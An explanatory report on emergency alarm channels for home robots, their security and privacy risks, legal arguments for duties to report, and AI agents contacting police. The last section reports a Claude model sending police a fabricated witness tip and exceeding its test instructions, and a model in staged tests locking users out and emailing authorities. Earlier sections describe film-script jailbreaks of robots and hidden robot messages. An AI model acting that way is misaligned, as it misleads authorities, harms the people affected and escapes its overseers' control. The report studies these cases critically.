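# Emergency alert channels for robots, and the security risks of connecting robots to networks

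## What a separate alarm line in a robot would do, and what could go wrong with it

An alert channel is a link used only to send emergency messages from a machine to people who can respond. New cars in Europe have one called eCall, and ships carry distress beacons that work much like it. Some researchers and engineers want robots to have one too, on separate hardware, so that it keeps working when someone has hacked the robot's main computer, is misusing the robot or has cut its internet connection.

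Suppose a couple share a flat with a home robot that the man bought. The account is in his name, the app is on his phone and the Wi-Fi router is his. If he attacks his partner, the robot's cameras record the attack and its software can place a call, but he can stop the robot from his phone or unplug the router before the call goes out. Or suppose a stranger has broken into the robot over the internet and is steering it around the flat. Any warning would have to leave through the computer that the stranger controls. Such break-ins are feasible. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), an investigation by The Verge found that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could open 13 million conversations across what appeared to be Energize Lab's whole active fleet.

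In both versions of the scene, the robot's ordinary connection may be working perfectly, but the problem is who controls it. A separate alarm line is meant to keep that person from controlling the alarm too, by using a transmitter that neither the app nor the main computer can switch off.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) presents an early version of the idea through a fictional accident. An old woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and lies on the floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly about the flat. The fictional investigators find that the robot kept losing its connection to the home hub, which linked it to the flat's fall sensors, and that disinfectant had damaged the robot's own sensors. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked anyway because its signal ran through the same hub. Even if the robot had detected the fall,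 it could not have called for help without the hub. It told Rose aloud that it had lost the connection, but she most likely did not understand the problem. The investigators' top recommendation is a backup link that can send text messages over the mobile phone network, which the robot would use to alert a maintenance engineer whenever the Wi-Fi fails.

A spare modem lets a robot send alerts when its Wi-Fi fails. It does little to protect against an intruder if it is wired to the main computer, because whoever controls that computer also controls the modem. Backup and isolation are separate features, and a robot can easily have one without the other.

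### How a robot is connected, and why makers want the link

A modern robot has a main computer that reads the cameras and microphones and plans the movements, and the radios are connected to that computer. For example, 1X lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G for *NEO*, its humanoid home robot. Wi-Fi reaches the internet through the household router, while the 5G modem needs no router. Bluetooth covers a few metres, enough for a phone or a set-up app. The owner can use these links to pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, and a 1X employee can use them to guide it through chores it has not learned.

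Most of this depends on outbound access, the robot's ability to open connections to computers outside its own site. Over these connections the robot sends its maker or operator largely telemetry, which is data about its state or surroundings. It also receives over-the-air updates, which are new software delivered through the network, among other things. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Prague research institute CIIRC CTU, treats both telemetry and updates as standard in the humanoid business by now. The best-studied case, the Unitree G1, reportedly sent telemetry to remote servers every five minutes.

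Makers have decent reasons for wanting robots connected. Updates repair faults, including security faults, and a robot that never connects keeps all the faults it left the factory with. Remote staff can help a robot that is stuck. Large AI models often run on rented servers because they need more computing power than a robot can carry. Makers also use data from customers' robots to improve their products. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, said in eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." A disconnected robot would therefore improve more slowly, and perhaps the maker would rather not sell one.

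There are several stopping points between full connection and none:

- A fully connected robot can reach any computer on the internet, and the maker can reach the robot at any hour.
- On a separated network the robot sits behind its own firewall, with no direct route to the internet, and only traffic that somebody has approved in advance gets through.
- A one-way link uses a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in one direction and physically cannot carry it back.
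- An air gap is the absence of any network connection between the robot and the outside.

CIIRC CTU recommends the separated network for most organisations, with the AI models running on a local machine inside the same protected zone. It accepts that the air gap gives the highest assurance against leaks, but the owner then loses remote control, over-the-air updates and part of the AI.

An alert channel is hard to place on this scale. Adding one to an air-gapped robot removes the air gap, although a channel that can only transmit exposes the robot much less than an ordinary modem would. If the robot is already fully connected, the alarm may still work after a break-in, but the rest of the machine remains as exposed as before.

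### What sets off the alert

The trigger is whatever sets off an alert. It can be a fixed sensor rule, a person pressing a button, or an AI's judgement.

Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, built a fixed rule for a robot dog, the Unitree Go1, meant to live with an older person. The software looks for four signs: a sudden fall (F), prolonged lying (L), prolonged eye closure (E) and spoken distress (V), such as "I cannot get up". Each counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and they add up to a risk score:

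R = min(1, 0.55F + 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.50V)

At a score of 0.50, the robot stops, plays the question "Are you okay?" and waits 60 seconds for an answer. The wait drops to 40 seconds at 0.70 and 20 seconds at 0.90. Lying down or eye closure alone scores below 0.50 but still starts a 60-second check. New signs can only shorten a countdown. If nobody confirms that all is well, the system sounds an alarm and sends alerts over the home network. It can also email and text chosen contacts. In staged trials, the system entered emergency mode about 27 seconds after the first sign when the person fell and then lay down, and after the full minute when there was only a fall.

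The vision software that detects the fall is a trained model and can be wrong, but a fixed rule turns its evidence into an alert. The main advantage of a fixed rule is that anyone can check it by hand. The evidence that this one works in a home is thin. One researcher acted out all 25 physical trials in a laboratory, and nobody measured whether the remote messages arrived. The sensing, processing and alerts also ran outside the robot dog, with a laptop hosting the main software, so the prototype shows how to time an alert but not how to isolate one.

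A button is simpler: in the same prototype, pressing HELP or saying the word skips the countdown, so the person in danger decides, and there is no doubt afterwards about why the alert went out. But Meng and colleagues cite research on alarm pendants in which many older owners did not press the button in a real emergency because they did not want to burden others. Someone under attack in a kitchen may also be unable to reach the button.

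The remaining option is AI judgement, which tempts designers most in the case of the assault because it is hard to write a sensor rule that distinguishes a beating from rough play, but people can manipulate these models. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which researchers used only text prompts to get AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. The systems refused an order to hit someone but complied when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device. If a film script can bypass the safeguards against such acts, there is little reason to trust the same model to decide whether to call the police. Barez wants safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.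 The argument extends fairly easily to alarms.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a compromise for robots controlled by a language model. Its gate rejects any ordinary action that lacks valid, current authorisation, and also rejects actions when the gate itself has a fault. This could prevent the robot from calling for help, so a separate policy allows the model a short list of pre-authorised emergency actions, including stopping and requesting human assistance, under narrow conditions fixed in advance.

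### Who receives it

An alert can go to the emergency services, the robot's maker, a monitoring firm, or a designated contact such as a daughter or neighbour.

The most direct route is to send the alert to an emergency call centre, which answers 112 or 911 calls and sends help, but mistakes there also harm the public most. RapidSOS, a company that sells such connections, describes today's robots and driverless vehicles as completely isolated from the 911 network. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the products below give little reason to doubt the claim for home robots.

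Routing the alert through a company puts a person between the device and the emergency services. Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs* describe how this works for its Echo speakers, which are not robots but have the same problem. A subscriber says "Alexa, call for help" and reaches a trained agent, who can ask for police, fire or ambulance but does not do so automatically. If the caller disconnects without speaking, the agent may ring back, and if nobody answers, the agent calls up to three emergency contacts and asks their permission to send help. In 2022 Amazon announced a similar service for small businesses using Astro, its wheeled robot, in which the robot drives towards a triggered alarm while human monitors watch through its cameras and decide whether to call the authorities.

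Home robots usually send alerts to designated contacts. Fortune (2023) describes a widow who fell in her TV room, shaken but unhurt, and called out to ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion, which dialled her neighbour and then her daughter in another state. This works well for a fall and keeps strangers out of the house, but it works badly in the kitchen scene because the man who set up the robot also chose the contacts and probably listed his own number first.

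### Four ways the channel can fail

The channel can let an attacker in. Any link that receives data, even a confirmation or a software update, contains code that somebody can try to break. The worst flaws allow remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on the device without touching it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on a new database in which most robot weaknesses can be attacked without physical contact. An alert channel may also contain a backdoor, which is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. Someone may have planted it, left it by mistake or built it because the law required it. The owner could not close the backdoor, because the channel is designed so that the owner cannot switch it off.

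A separate alarm line can leak private data. A robot in a bedroom records much more than emergencies, and an alert with live video shows the home to whoever receives it. CIIRC CTU points out that even motor positions and movement logs, collected for long enough, reveal a household's routines and the layout of its rooms. The authorities may also want the data. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) warns that legal duties to monitor communications, if extended to robots, could turn the robots into "cognitive extensions of the state".

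A separate alarm line can send false alerts, by mistake or on purpose. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a person asleep on the sofa may not hear the robot's question, and the system then raises the alarm after a minute. Someone could also spoof an alert by sending a message that appears to come from another device. Amazon warns subscribers that some local responders fine people for false calls. Fines may deter careless households, but they are unlikely to deter an intruder who controls tens of thousands of robots and can make them all send alerts at once.

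Finally, the channel can be unavailable when somebody needs it. Amazon's service stops when the power or internet goes out, which the company acknowledges may happen in a storm. An attacker can jam the radio or break the robot. The message may also reach nobody. Bitdefender describes a police patrol robot with an emergency button that failed to act when someone in a park reported a crime to it.

A remedy for one of these four problems can make another worse. A return path lets a call centre ask questions and cancel a mistaken alert, but it also gives attackers a way to target the system. Video helps an operator dismiss a false alert, but it shows a stranger the inside of the home. A countdown prevents many ambulance calls for people who are only napping, but it also gives a violent partner up to a minute to say "okay" on the victim's behalf.

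### Scattered proposals and no product

The written proposals come from separate lines of work. Winfield and colleagues proposed a backup link in work on accident investigation, and *AuthGuard-R* proposed protected requests for help as part of defending robots against hijacked instructions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends emergency channels for warnings about imminent AI threats, modelled on an existing system for urgent intelligence, but these channels are for the staff of a government project to build artificial general intelligence. None of the three describes a complete alarm line for a robot, with isolated hardware, a defined trigger and a named recipient.

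No robot on sale appears to have a separate alarm line either. The evidence is mainly the makers' own descriptions, so an undocumented feature is possible, but a company would probably advertise one. ElliQ comes with a statement that it is not an emergency device and that users should call 911. It can notify a primary contact, but it needs mains power and Wi-Fi to work. The EBO X, a small rolling home robot, can detect a fall and alert chosen contacts by phone call, text or email, according to CyberGuy's *How this robot helps you protect and connect your home*, which mentions no separate hardware for the purpose.

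Doova, a robot for older people living alone that Tuya Smart (2026) unveiled in September, comes closest to the idea in its marketing. A user who falls can call out "Hey Tuya, help", and the robot drives over and its software assesses the situation. If it detects no response within 60 seconds, it starts a live video call to the family. Tuya Smart's announcement mentions neither the emergency services nor a backup connection. Knutsson (2026), in *AI robot for seniors can alert family after a call for help*, notes that key privacy questions remain unanswered. NEO does have a 5G modem, which could send an alert when the router is down, but 1X lists no emergency use for the modem.

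## Proposals that robots in the home should report danger

In July 2017 sheriff's deputies near Albuquerque, New Mexico, credited an Amazon Echo speaker with calling 911 during an assault. According to the television station KIRO 7, deputies said a man had threatened his girlfriend with a handgun and hit her in the face with it while her child was in the house. Deputies said he asked her whether she had called the sheriff, and Alexa, the speaker's voice assistant, processed his question as a command. The sheriff said the technology had possibly helped save a life.

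Amazon denied that Alexa had made the call. "Alexa cannot call 911," a spokeswoman said in a statement that Boston 25 News carried. When KIRO 7 asked an Echo to call 911, it replied with an apology and a suggestion to use a phone. The sheriff's office then softened its claim, saying that it presumed Alexa had made the call but did not know. Its main evidence was the 911 recording, in which the woman yells "Alexa, call 911". The recording does not prove that Alexa placed the call, because the line must already have been open when she said this. She may have been repeating an earlier command, or somebody may have dialled from a phone.

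Whoever placed the call, the case shows a risk that alarm designers need to consider. When a dispatcher calls back to check an alert, the attacker can learn that someone has raised one. According to Jason Zenor's *If You See Something, Say Something* (2021), dispatchers called the house back, and the man saw the number on the caller ID, then beat his girlfriend and held her hostage. The standoff lasted six hours, according to ABA Journal's *Amazon disputes report that Alexa called 911 during a domestic assault*.

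### Zenor's argument for a duty to report

In both versions of the Albuquerque story, spoken words triggered the call. Zenor, who teaches communication at the State University of New York at Oswego, asks what should happen once a home assistant can recognise danger without a command, and whether the law should then require it to call. An AI's judgement, rather than a person's words, would then trigger the call.

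American law rarely requires people to report a crime unless they have a special responsibility for others, as doctors, teachers and social workers do. But about a third of states require everybody to report child abuse, and a dozen require people who process photographs to report signs of it. Photo labs are a useful precedent for Zenor because they are ordinary businesses that come across abuse while handling private material.

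Zenor describes four ways a duty to report danger could arise for a machine in the home. First, an AI good enough to be certified as a counsellor would take on a therapist's obligations, including the obligation to break confidence when a patient is about to hurt someone. Zenor thinks such a machine should come from a health-care provider and not be on general sale, so this duty would hardly apply to ordinary home robots. Second, ordinary robots could fall under state laws that punish any failure to report abuse, though the company would probably be liable, not the robot. Third, a company could create a contractual duty by promising in its terms of service to report. Fourth, a company could be liable for negligence if an injured person proved that it owed her a duty of care and breached it by not reporting, and that this caused an injury the company could have foreseen.

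Zenor expects some companies to build in reporting before a court decides whether they must, simply to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Zenor's example is Facebook, whose software flags posts that suggest a risk of suicide. Facebook's staff can then contact the police, which they did for 3,500 "wellness checks" in 2018. Facebook admitted after the first year that the software had flagged too many people who were not at risk.

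If companies choose reporting, Zenor wants them to tell customers, and considers an opt-in scheme the most practical. Such a scheme is sensible for somebody who lives alone and fears an overdose, but close to useless when a violent partner holds the account and decides whether to opt in. Zenor also argues that people who invite a device into their home accept the risk that it will report them, much as they do with a guest, provided they knew it could. That argument doesn't cover people who never invited the device, who may include the girlfriend, the child and the visitor.

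Zenor also considers immunity for companies that report. Many states already have "permissive reporting" laws, which protect people from lawsuits when they disclose a confidence to prevent harm. Extending these laws to technology companies would remove one reason not to report. Zenor then leans towards making reporting mandatory, arguing that if photo labs had to report abuse, in-home AI, which will encounter far more of it, should have to as well. Zenor does not fully reconcile this argument with the article's much more cautious conclusion, which insists that people keep a right to private lives even when they need outside help and warns that reporting without consent would greatly change what people expect of privacy at home.

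The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches by the government. Police generally need a warrant to search a home, and in 2018 the Supreme Court also required one for mobile phone location records. But the amendment does not bind private parties, so the police may use what a neighbour volunteers, and the same might apply to what a robot reports on its own. Officers who reasonably believe that someone inside is hurt or in danger can then enter without a warrant and act on any drugs they see in plain view. A call about an overdose or a depressed resident could therefore lead to a prosecution.

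Zenor leaves open whether courts would treat the robot as the owner's property, which would make taking its information a seizure, or as something closer to a person who chose to speak. A legal duty to report might weaken the comparison with a concerned neighbour, because a maker forced by statute to watch and report looks more like an agent of the police.

### Telling someone at home first

In Zenor's milder option, the machine would warn the likely victim before contacting anyone outside the home. Police visits can go badly, particularly when officers have little training in handling mental illness or drugs. Someone may also be upset for only a few minutes, while a mistaken report starts a process that is hard to stop. The warning would have to be inconspicuous, since abusers try to control what their victims do. The software would also need to weigh volume, tone and how often incidents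 occur, so that sarcasm or exaggeration did not trigger it.

An earlier proposal, Dougherty's *Alexa, Are You My Doctor?*, responds to a patent that Amazon received in 2018 for inferring a speaker's age, health and emotional state from the voice. It proposes widening the definition of a licensed mental health professional in Massachusetts law to include assistants that make such diagnoses, which would give them a duty to report when a young person is at risk of suicide. On hearing a phrase such as "Alexa, I want to commit suicide", the assistant would first automatically send a notification to the owner's phone, worded to avoid panic. It would then ask follow-up questions, weigh risk factors such as a known mood disorder or a search for means of suicide, and decide whether the situation was an emergency.

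Early notification is meant to let a human step in before the machine's mistakes do harm. Dougherty had reason to worry about such mistakes, citing a study in which 29% of the assistants' medical recommendations were potentially harmful and 16% potentially fatal. Those assistants are long out of date, but improving the software does not resolve who should be notified first. When a teenager is suicidal, the owner is probably a parent who can check on them in person, but if the owner is violent, Dougherty's order of steps warns the owner before anyone else.

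### Warnings that an attacker does not notice

A robot cannot easily whisper to a victim when the attacker is in the same room. Cooney, Järpe and Vinel (2021) proposed in *"Robot Steganography"?* that robots should be able to send hidden warnings. Steganography hides the fact that a message exists. Encryption scrambles a message's contents, but an onlooker can still see that it is being sent.

The three researchers, at Halmstad University in Sweden, used speculative design, writing short stories about future robots without asking whether present technology could do what the stories described. They came up with eight scenarios, four about self-driving vehicles and four about humanoid helpers, and presented one of each in detail.

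The first example concerns a truck called KITTEN. Its driver, Oscar, has been meeting extremists and missing his medicine, and is now speeding through a crowded old town that is not on his usual route. But he always drives aggressively, so the signs are ambiguous. If the truck called the police by mistake, he could lose his job. If it was right but the police did not believe it, he might disable its security feature or find another vehicle. The truck therefore hides an "orange" warning in its network traffic to nearby street equipment, which includes spikes that can rise to stop a vehicle. It keeps an emergency brake and an open call for help in reserve.

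The other story takes place in a care home. A cleaning robot enters the room of Charlie, who has late-stage dementia, and detects bruises on his arms, a window left open for hours and no sign of breakfast. Oliver, his main carer, has threatened to punish him before. The robot has no permission to contact the authorities, and Oliver can read its logs, so he might find out if it sent an ordinary digital message. It finds Oliver at reception talking to a man called Bob, waves to Bob from behind Oliver's back, and shows a message on its screen asking Bob to check on Charlie discreetly.

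Cooney and colleagues conclude that a hidden warning is useful when two conditions hold. First, danger is highly probable, but the robot is either unsure of the threat or has no right to assess it. Second, an open message is a bad idea because the attacker might notice and retaliate, the attacker has jammed the radio, or the person who could help has no computer to receive it. If someone has fired shots and the threat is plain, the robot can simply call for help.

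The first condition explains why the paper opposes letting the robot decide on its own to call the police. A mistake could do extreme harm, so the paper expresses hesitation about putting "such power in the hands of a fallible robot" and calls for a second opinion, possibly from a human. In the care-home story, a false warning does very little harm, because Bob looks into a room and finds that Charlie is fine. But Oliver could lose his job over a false accusation to the police. Later, however, the paper argues that people can probably trust a system that might betray them or make mistakes, since they already trust humans with similar power. This argument is weak because a cleaning robot cannot explain a false accusation or take responsibility for it, as a nurse can.

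To test whether a robot can hide messages, the researchers filmed Baxter, a two-armed robot, and asked 20 staff and students to watch two pairs of videos and pick the one in each pair that contained hidden messages. In the first pair, Baxter appeared to be vacuuming while one gripper opened and closed to spell SOS in Morse code. The other arm blocked the view, and the vacuum noise covered the clicks. The researchers also hid text in the files that controlled the robot's arm and face by changing the least significant bits, which affect the movement or picture least. In the second pair, short and slightly longer pauses in Baxter's speech stood for dots and dashes, and a sound file contained more hidden text.

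Eleven of the 20 participants chose correctly in the first pair and ten in the second. That is 21 of 40 guesses, or 52.5%, about what chance would produce. Of the 13 people who left comments, ten said they had seen no obvious difference and guessed. The sample is small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 37% to 68%. The participants also watched for only about three minutes in all, while an abuser might live with the robot for years. The study did not test whether a bystander like Bob, for whom the signal is intended, would notice a gripper spelling SOS.

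Letting robots send hidden messages creates a security risk. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could reprogram robots to send secret messages about potential targets. Like spyware, such a robot can send information without its household noticing, and an owner who checks its traffic for leaks might not be able to tell a call for help from a message to a burglar.

Martin Cooney returned to the subject of domestic violence with a co-author from the Swedish police. In *Designing Robots to Help Women*, Cooney, Klasén and Alonso-Fernandez (2024) note that attacks at home usually have no witnesses, and that repeated abuse can convince victims that nothing they do will help. They therefore want a response that the victim does not have to start. Their reasoning is a serious argument against relying on a button alone. They also warn that an attacker who learns of a secret signal may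 beat the victim more.

One paper complains that the EU's AI Act stops cameras from detecting a rape in real time and alerting the police. This seems overstated. The Act restricts police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, while software that recognises an assault without identifying anyone, or that runs in a private kitchen, raises different questions. The paper's prototype is a drone that searches for hidden cameras, an easier problem chosen partly because a failed intervention would do less harm.

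### How many of the alerts would be real

A simple calculation makes the case for a second opinion much stronger. The figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method. Suppose there are one million home robots, 1,000 real emergencies a year occur in front of them, and they detect 90% of these. Each robot also sends a false alert once every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, which would be impressive for a machine that has to tell a real fight from one in a film.

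The robots then send 900 true alerts a year. They also accumulate 365 million robot-days, which at one false alert per 10,000 gives 36,500 false alerts. Only about 2.4% of all alerts are real. In general, for N robots, E emergencies a year, a detection rate d and one false alert every T robot-days:

share of alerts that are real = dE / (dE + 365N/T)

For half the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to 900 a year, or one per robot about every 1,100 years.

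| Assumption | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 900 | 36,500 | 2.4% |
| Robots detect every emergency | 1,000 | 36,500 | 2.7% |
| Ten times as many emergencies | 9,000 | 36,500 | 19.8% |
| A person stops 95% of false alerts and 5% of true ones | 855 | 1,825 | 32% |
| One false alert per 405,000 robot-days | 900 | about 900 | 50% |

Better detection barely helps, because there are so many uneventful days on which a robot can raise a false alarm. The number of emergencies matters a lot, and 1,000 may be too low. Zenor cites an estimate that some form of domestic abuse affects ten million people in the United States each year, although much of it would never look like an emergency on camera. Human screening also helps, but in this example it misses 45 real emergencies and has strangers look into 36,500 homes where nothing was wrong.

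An alert system can still be useful when most of its alerts are false. People tolerate smoke alarms that go off mostly because of cooking, since whoever is cooking can deal with them. It would be harder to accept robot alerts that sent armed officers to people's homes 36,500 times a year for no reason, and dispatchers who know that 39 in 40 robot alerts are false will probably start giving them low priority. The calculation also leaves out deliberate false alerts. One from each of Energize Lab's 68,000 robots would add nearly two years' worth of false alerts in a single day.

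### Pressure from liability law

Even if those numbers persuade a maker to decide against automatic reporting, tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, might push the maker to adopt it. Tort law has a reputation for protecting privacy, but Eugene Volokh argues in *Tort Law vs. Privacy* (2014) that it can also reduce privacy by pushing businesses to investigate and monitor people in order to prevent harm.

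The mechanism is a test for negligence that takes its name from the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant who skipped a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability that it would have prevented the harm, and L the size of that harm. Technology makes monitoring cheaper, which lowers B, and more effective, which raises P. A precaution that nobody expected ten years ago can therefore become one that a jury expects. Volokh shows this happening with background checks on employees and with security cameras. Once cameras became cheap, courts began to hold that property owners could be negligent for not installing them.

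Volokh then applies this reasoning to products. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable danger. A car could email the police whenever it exceeded 75 miles an hour, or call 911 when it weaved as if its driver were drunk. Someone injured by a drunk driver might then sue the manufacturer for leaving the feature out. Volokh knew of no such case in 2014, but he thought the argument was strong enough to reach a jury unless a court rejected it to protect the driver's privacy.

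The law does little to discourage such reports. Suing over the disclosure of private facts generally requires publication to the public at large, so a message to the police would seldom qualify, and a customer's consent is usually a defence. In a later post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, Volokh extends the worry to Alexa, AI apps and other connected devices. The post responds to an article proposing that AI therapy apps should share the duty, which most states impose on human therapists, to warn people whom a patient plans to harm. Volokh finds the proposal legally plausible. If people think they have a right not to have their own belongings report on them, legislatures or courts may need to recognise that right.

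Some courts have already let privacy limit what hotels and landlords must do to watch guests and tenants, so the pressure can be resisted. A maker could also argue that B includes the harm done by false alerts, which in the example above means 36,500 needless visits a year. But the jury would be considering one dead victim and an inexpensive feature that might have saved her, while the households that the feature would have disturbed would not be in court. Volokh gives this as a reason to leave such questions to judges, who are more likely to consider the effects on third parties.

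Zenor's proposed immunity would protect companies that report danger from suits by customers who resent it, but a company that stayed silent because its customers wanted it to could still be sued for negligence. Reporting would become the safer choice for every maker, and the opt-in would probably not last. A law meant to keep reporting voluntary would also have to protect companies that respect their customers' wishes not to report.

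### Who controls the machine

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, and his co-authors object to the idea of using smart speakers against partner violence. They accept that it may be technically feasible. Patents filed by Google and work by other researchers suggest that speakers could detect screams, shouting and similar sounds. Their argument is mainly about power, according to Monash University's *Could smart speakers protect women against intimate partner violence?* (2023).

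Men are more likely to control the settings of these devices, and abusive men already use them to extend their control over women. A speaker that can detect more could therefore help the abuser. Sparrow also fears that the technology would make women "more responsible for their own safety while simultaneously disempowering them". People may ask why a woman did not use a detector that was on sale. Governments may also feel less pressure to deal with the social and economic conditions behind the violence if such a device is available.

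Design could address some of these problems. A manufacturer could make assault detection permanent, so that an abusive partner could not disable it, or give each adult private settings that the others cannot see. Separate alarm hardware would make permanent detection more credible. But permanent detection requires a microphone that is always on, including in the robots of everyone else in the building. Private settings work only if the victim has a phone her partner does not inspect, and she may well not have one.

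The political objection is harder to test. A state can both fund refuges and permit detectors, and supporters of detectors can fairly reply that existing policies have left many women in danger. Sparrow and his co-authors concede that the problem is urgent. They want survivors of such violence to have a say in the technology if anyone develops it.

The data a robot records is another danger. *Artificial Intelligence in Addressing Interpersonal Violence Against Vulnerable Populations*, a research review, identifies automated monitoring and prediction of violence as one of three major topics. It includes a warning from work on disabled women in India that leaked information can make victims more vulnerable. An abuser would have a strong motive to steal a log showing that his partner's robot has twice recorded signs of violence.

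### What owners say they want

People seem to want help in emergencies. In a national survey, *Examining Canadian Smart Home Technology Users’ Perceptions of Privacy, Risks, Safety*, 502 of 572 smart speaker users said that the speakers made them feel safer at home, though this doesn't show that they were safer. Of those 502, 57% said that the devices helped them connect with their families during emergencies.

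Family carers in *Caregiver Expectations of Interfacing With Voice Assistants to Support Complex Home Care* disagreed about an assistant that listens all the time and speaks up unprompted. Some saw it as valuable support, for instance if it could hear a fall and notify them, while others saw it as an invasion of their homes.

For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans about a fictional home robot. They combined features from five real products, including Amazon's Astro and the EBO X, and told participants that the robot was real so that they would take it seriously. One woman said it would make her feel safer because she could ask it to dial 911. A man liked the thought of a "watchdog" that would notify the family if anything happened to his mother. In neither case would the robot call emergency services on its own initiative.

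Other participants worried about what the robot would know. One asked whether somebody could use the information against them. Another, who feared that others could use the robot to abuse and harass her, wanted a kill switch that would stop all recording. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common such views are, but the kill switch poses a design problem. It would disable any alarm that depends on an AI's judgement, because the AI would have no information to judge by. An emergency button with its own transmitter could still work, since it needs neither camera nor microphone.

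## AI agents that contacted the police or other authorities

Some AI systems can already contact the police without a robot body. These agents are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account. One agent sent a false tip to a real police department in July 2026, and researchers have staged crimes in front of other agents to see whether they would report them. These cases are the closest thing to a track record for using an AI's judgement to trigger an emergency alert.

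### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Nobody had asked it to look into the case. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model visited randomly selected web pages, invented an example task for each one and performed it. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police department launched to gather tips about open homicides, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

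The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but did not bar it from submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

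The tip entered the department's records, but the email announcing it went to spam. Police said nobody reviewed the tip and it never reached the centre that vets such information, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic found the submission on 28 September while reviewing old test logs. It shut down the test that day but, according to the department, did not notify the police until 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October and says the company shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete.

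The department called the delay "unacceptable". It saw no sign of a breach and credited its human-review safeguards with limiting the damage, but it objected to an AI presenting made-up information as if it came from a witness. The department seems to give human review slightly too much credit, because the spam filter discarded the tip before anyone could review it. The filter would probably also discard a true anonymous tip if the contact fields were blank.

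Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies the tip among the sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. The company thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in the report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation fits the Philadelphia case poorly, since nothing had blocked the model and it was carrying out a task that its instructions had left open.

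In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the final step. Several times, Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown also relays a report that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. The department processed none of them.

These mistakes matter for alarm lines because the model made them without ever deciding whether somebody needed help. If a robot's main software can operate the alert channel, a routine error such as misreading a menu can result in a call to the police, and better recognition of violence would not prevent it. The Philadelphia form also had no way to detect that the witness was a machine. An alert channel could at least label every message as coming from a device and immediately send the maker a copy, so that the maker would not take ten weeks to notice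 a mistake.

Anthropic is modifying its training to reduce such behaviour, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It has also built software that blocked all the reported cases when the company tested it on them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for internal evaluations. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that clearer limits in the test instructions might have prevented some failures. But ambiguous tasks come up every day in ordinary use, so Anthropic wants several layers of defence, not just training.

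The company investigated itself, and the police learned of the tip only because the company told them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. The headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) also mentioned a White House mandate for AI companies to report security incidents. Such a mandate would have shortened the nine-day wait in this case only if it covered false reports as well as break-ins.

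### Tests with staged crimes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety-testing document released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, had described a more deliberate kind of reporting. Testers placed the model in fictional scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and gave it a command line and a prompt with phrases such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under those conditions, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it wrote to the US drug regulator about a company's plan to falsify clinical trial data.

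A researcher's tweet about these findings caused an outcry. In *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, Dubach thinks most of the outrage came from people who misunderstood how many conditions had to be met before the model would act. An ordinary chatbot conversation doesn't give the model the tools or the instruction to be bold. A home robot with a phone line and orders to keep the family safe might well have both.

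The developer Theo Browne turned the drug-trial scenario into a repeatable test called SnitchBench. The model plays an assistant at a fictional healthcare company and reads internal documents that show a cover-up. Some versions give it an email tool and others give it a command line. One prompt includes an instruction to act boldly in the service of integrity and public welfare, and another leaves this out.

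A second AI model then reads the logs and looks for attempts to contact the government or the media. Simon Willison, a programmer who recreated the experiment, published the scoring rules, which exclude messages to the company's own compliance or legal department. A model that alerts only the compliance office therefore gets the same score as one that does nothing, although many people would consider the alert sensible.

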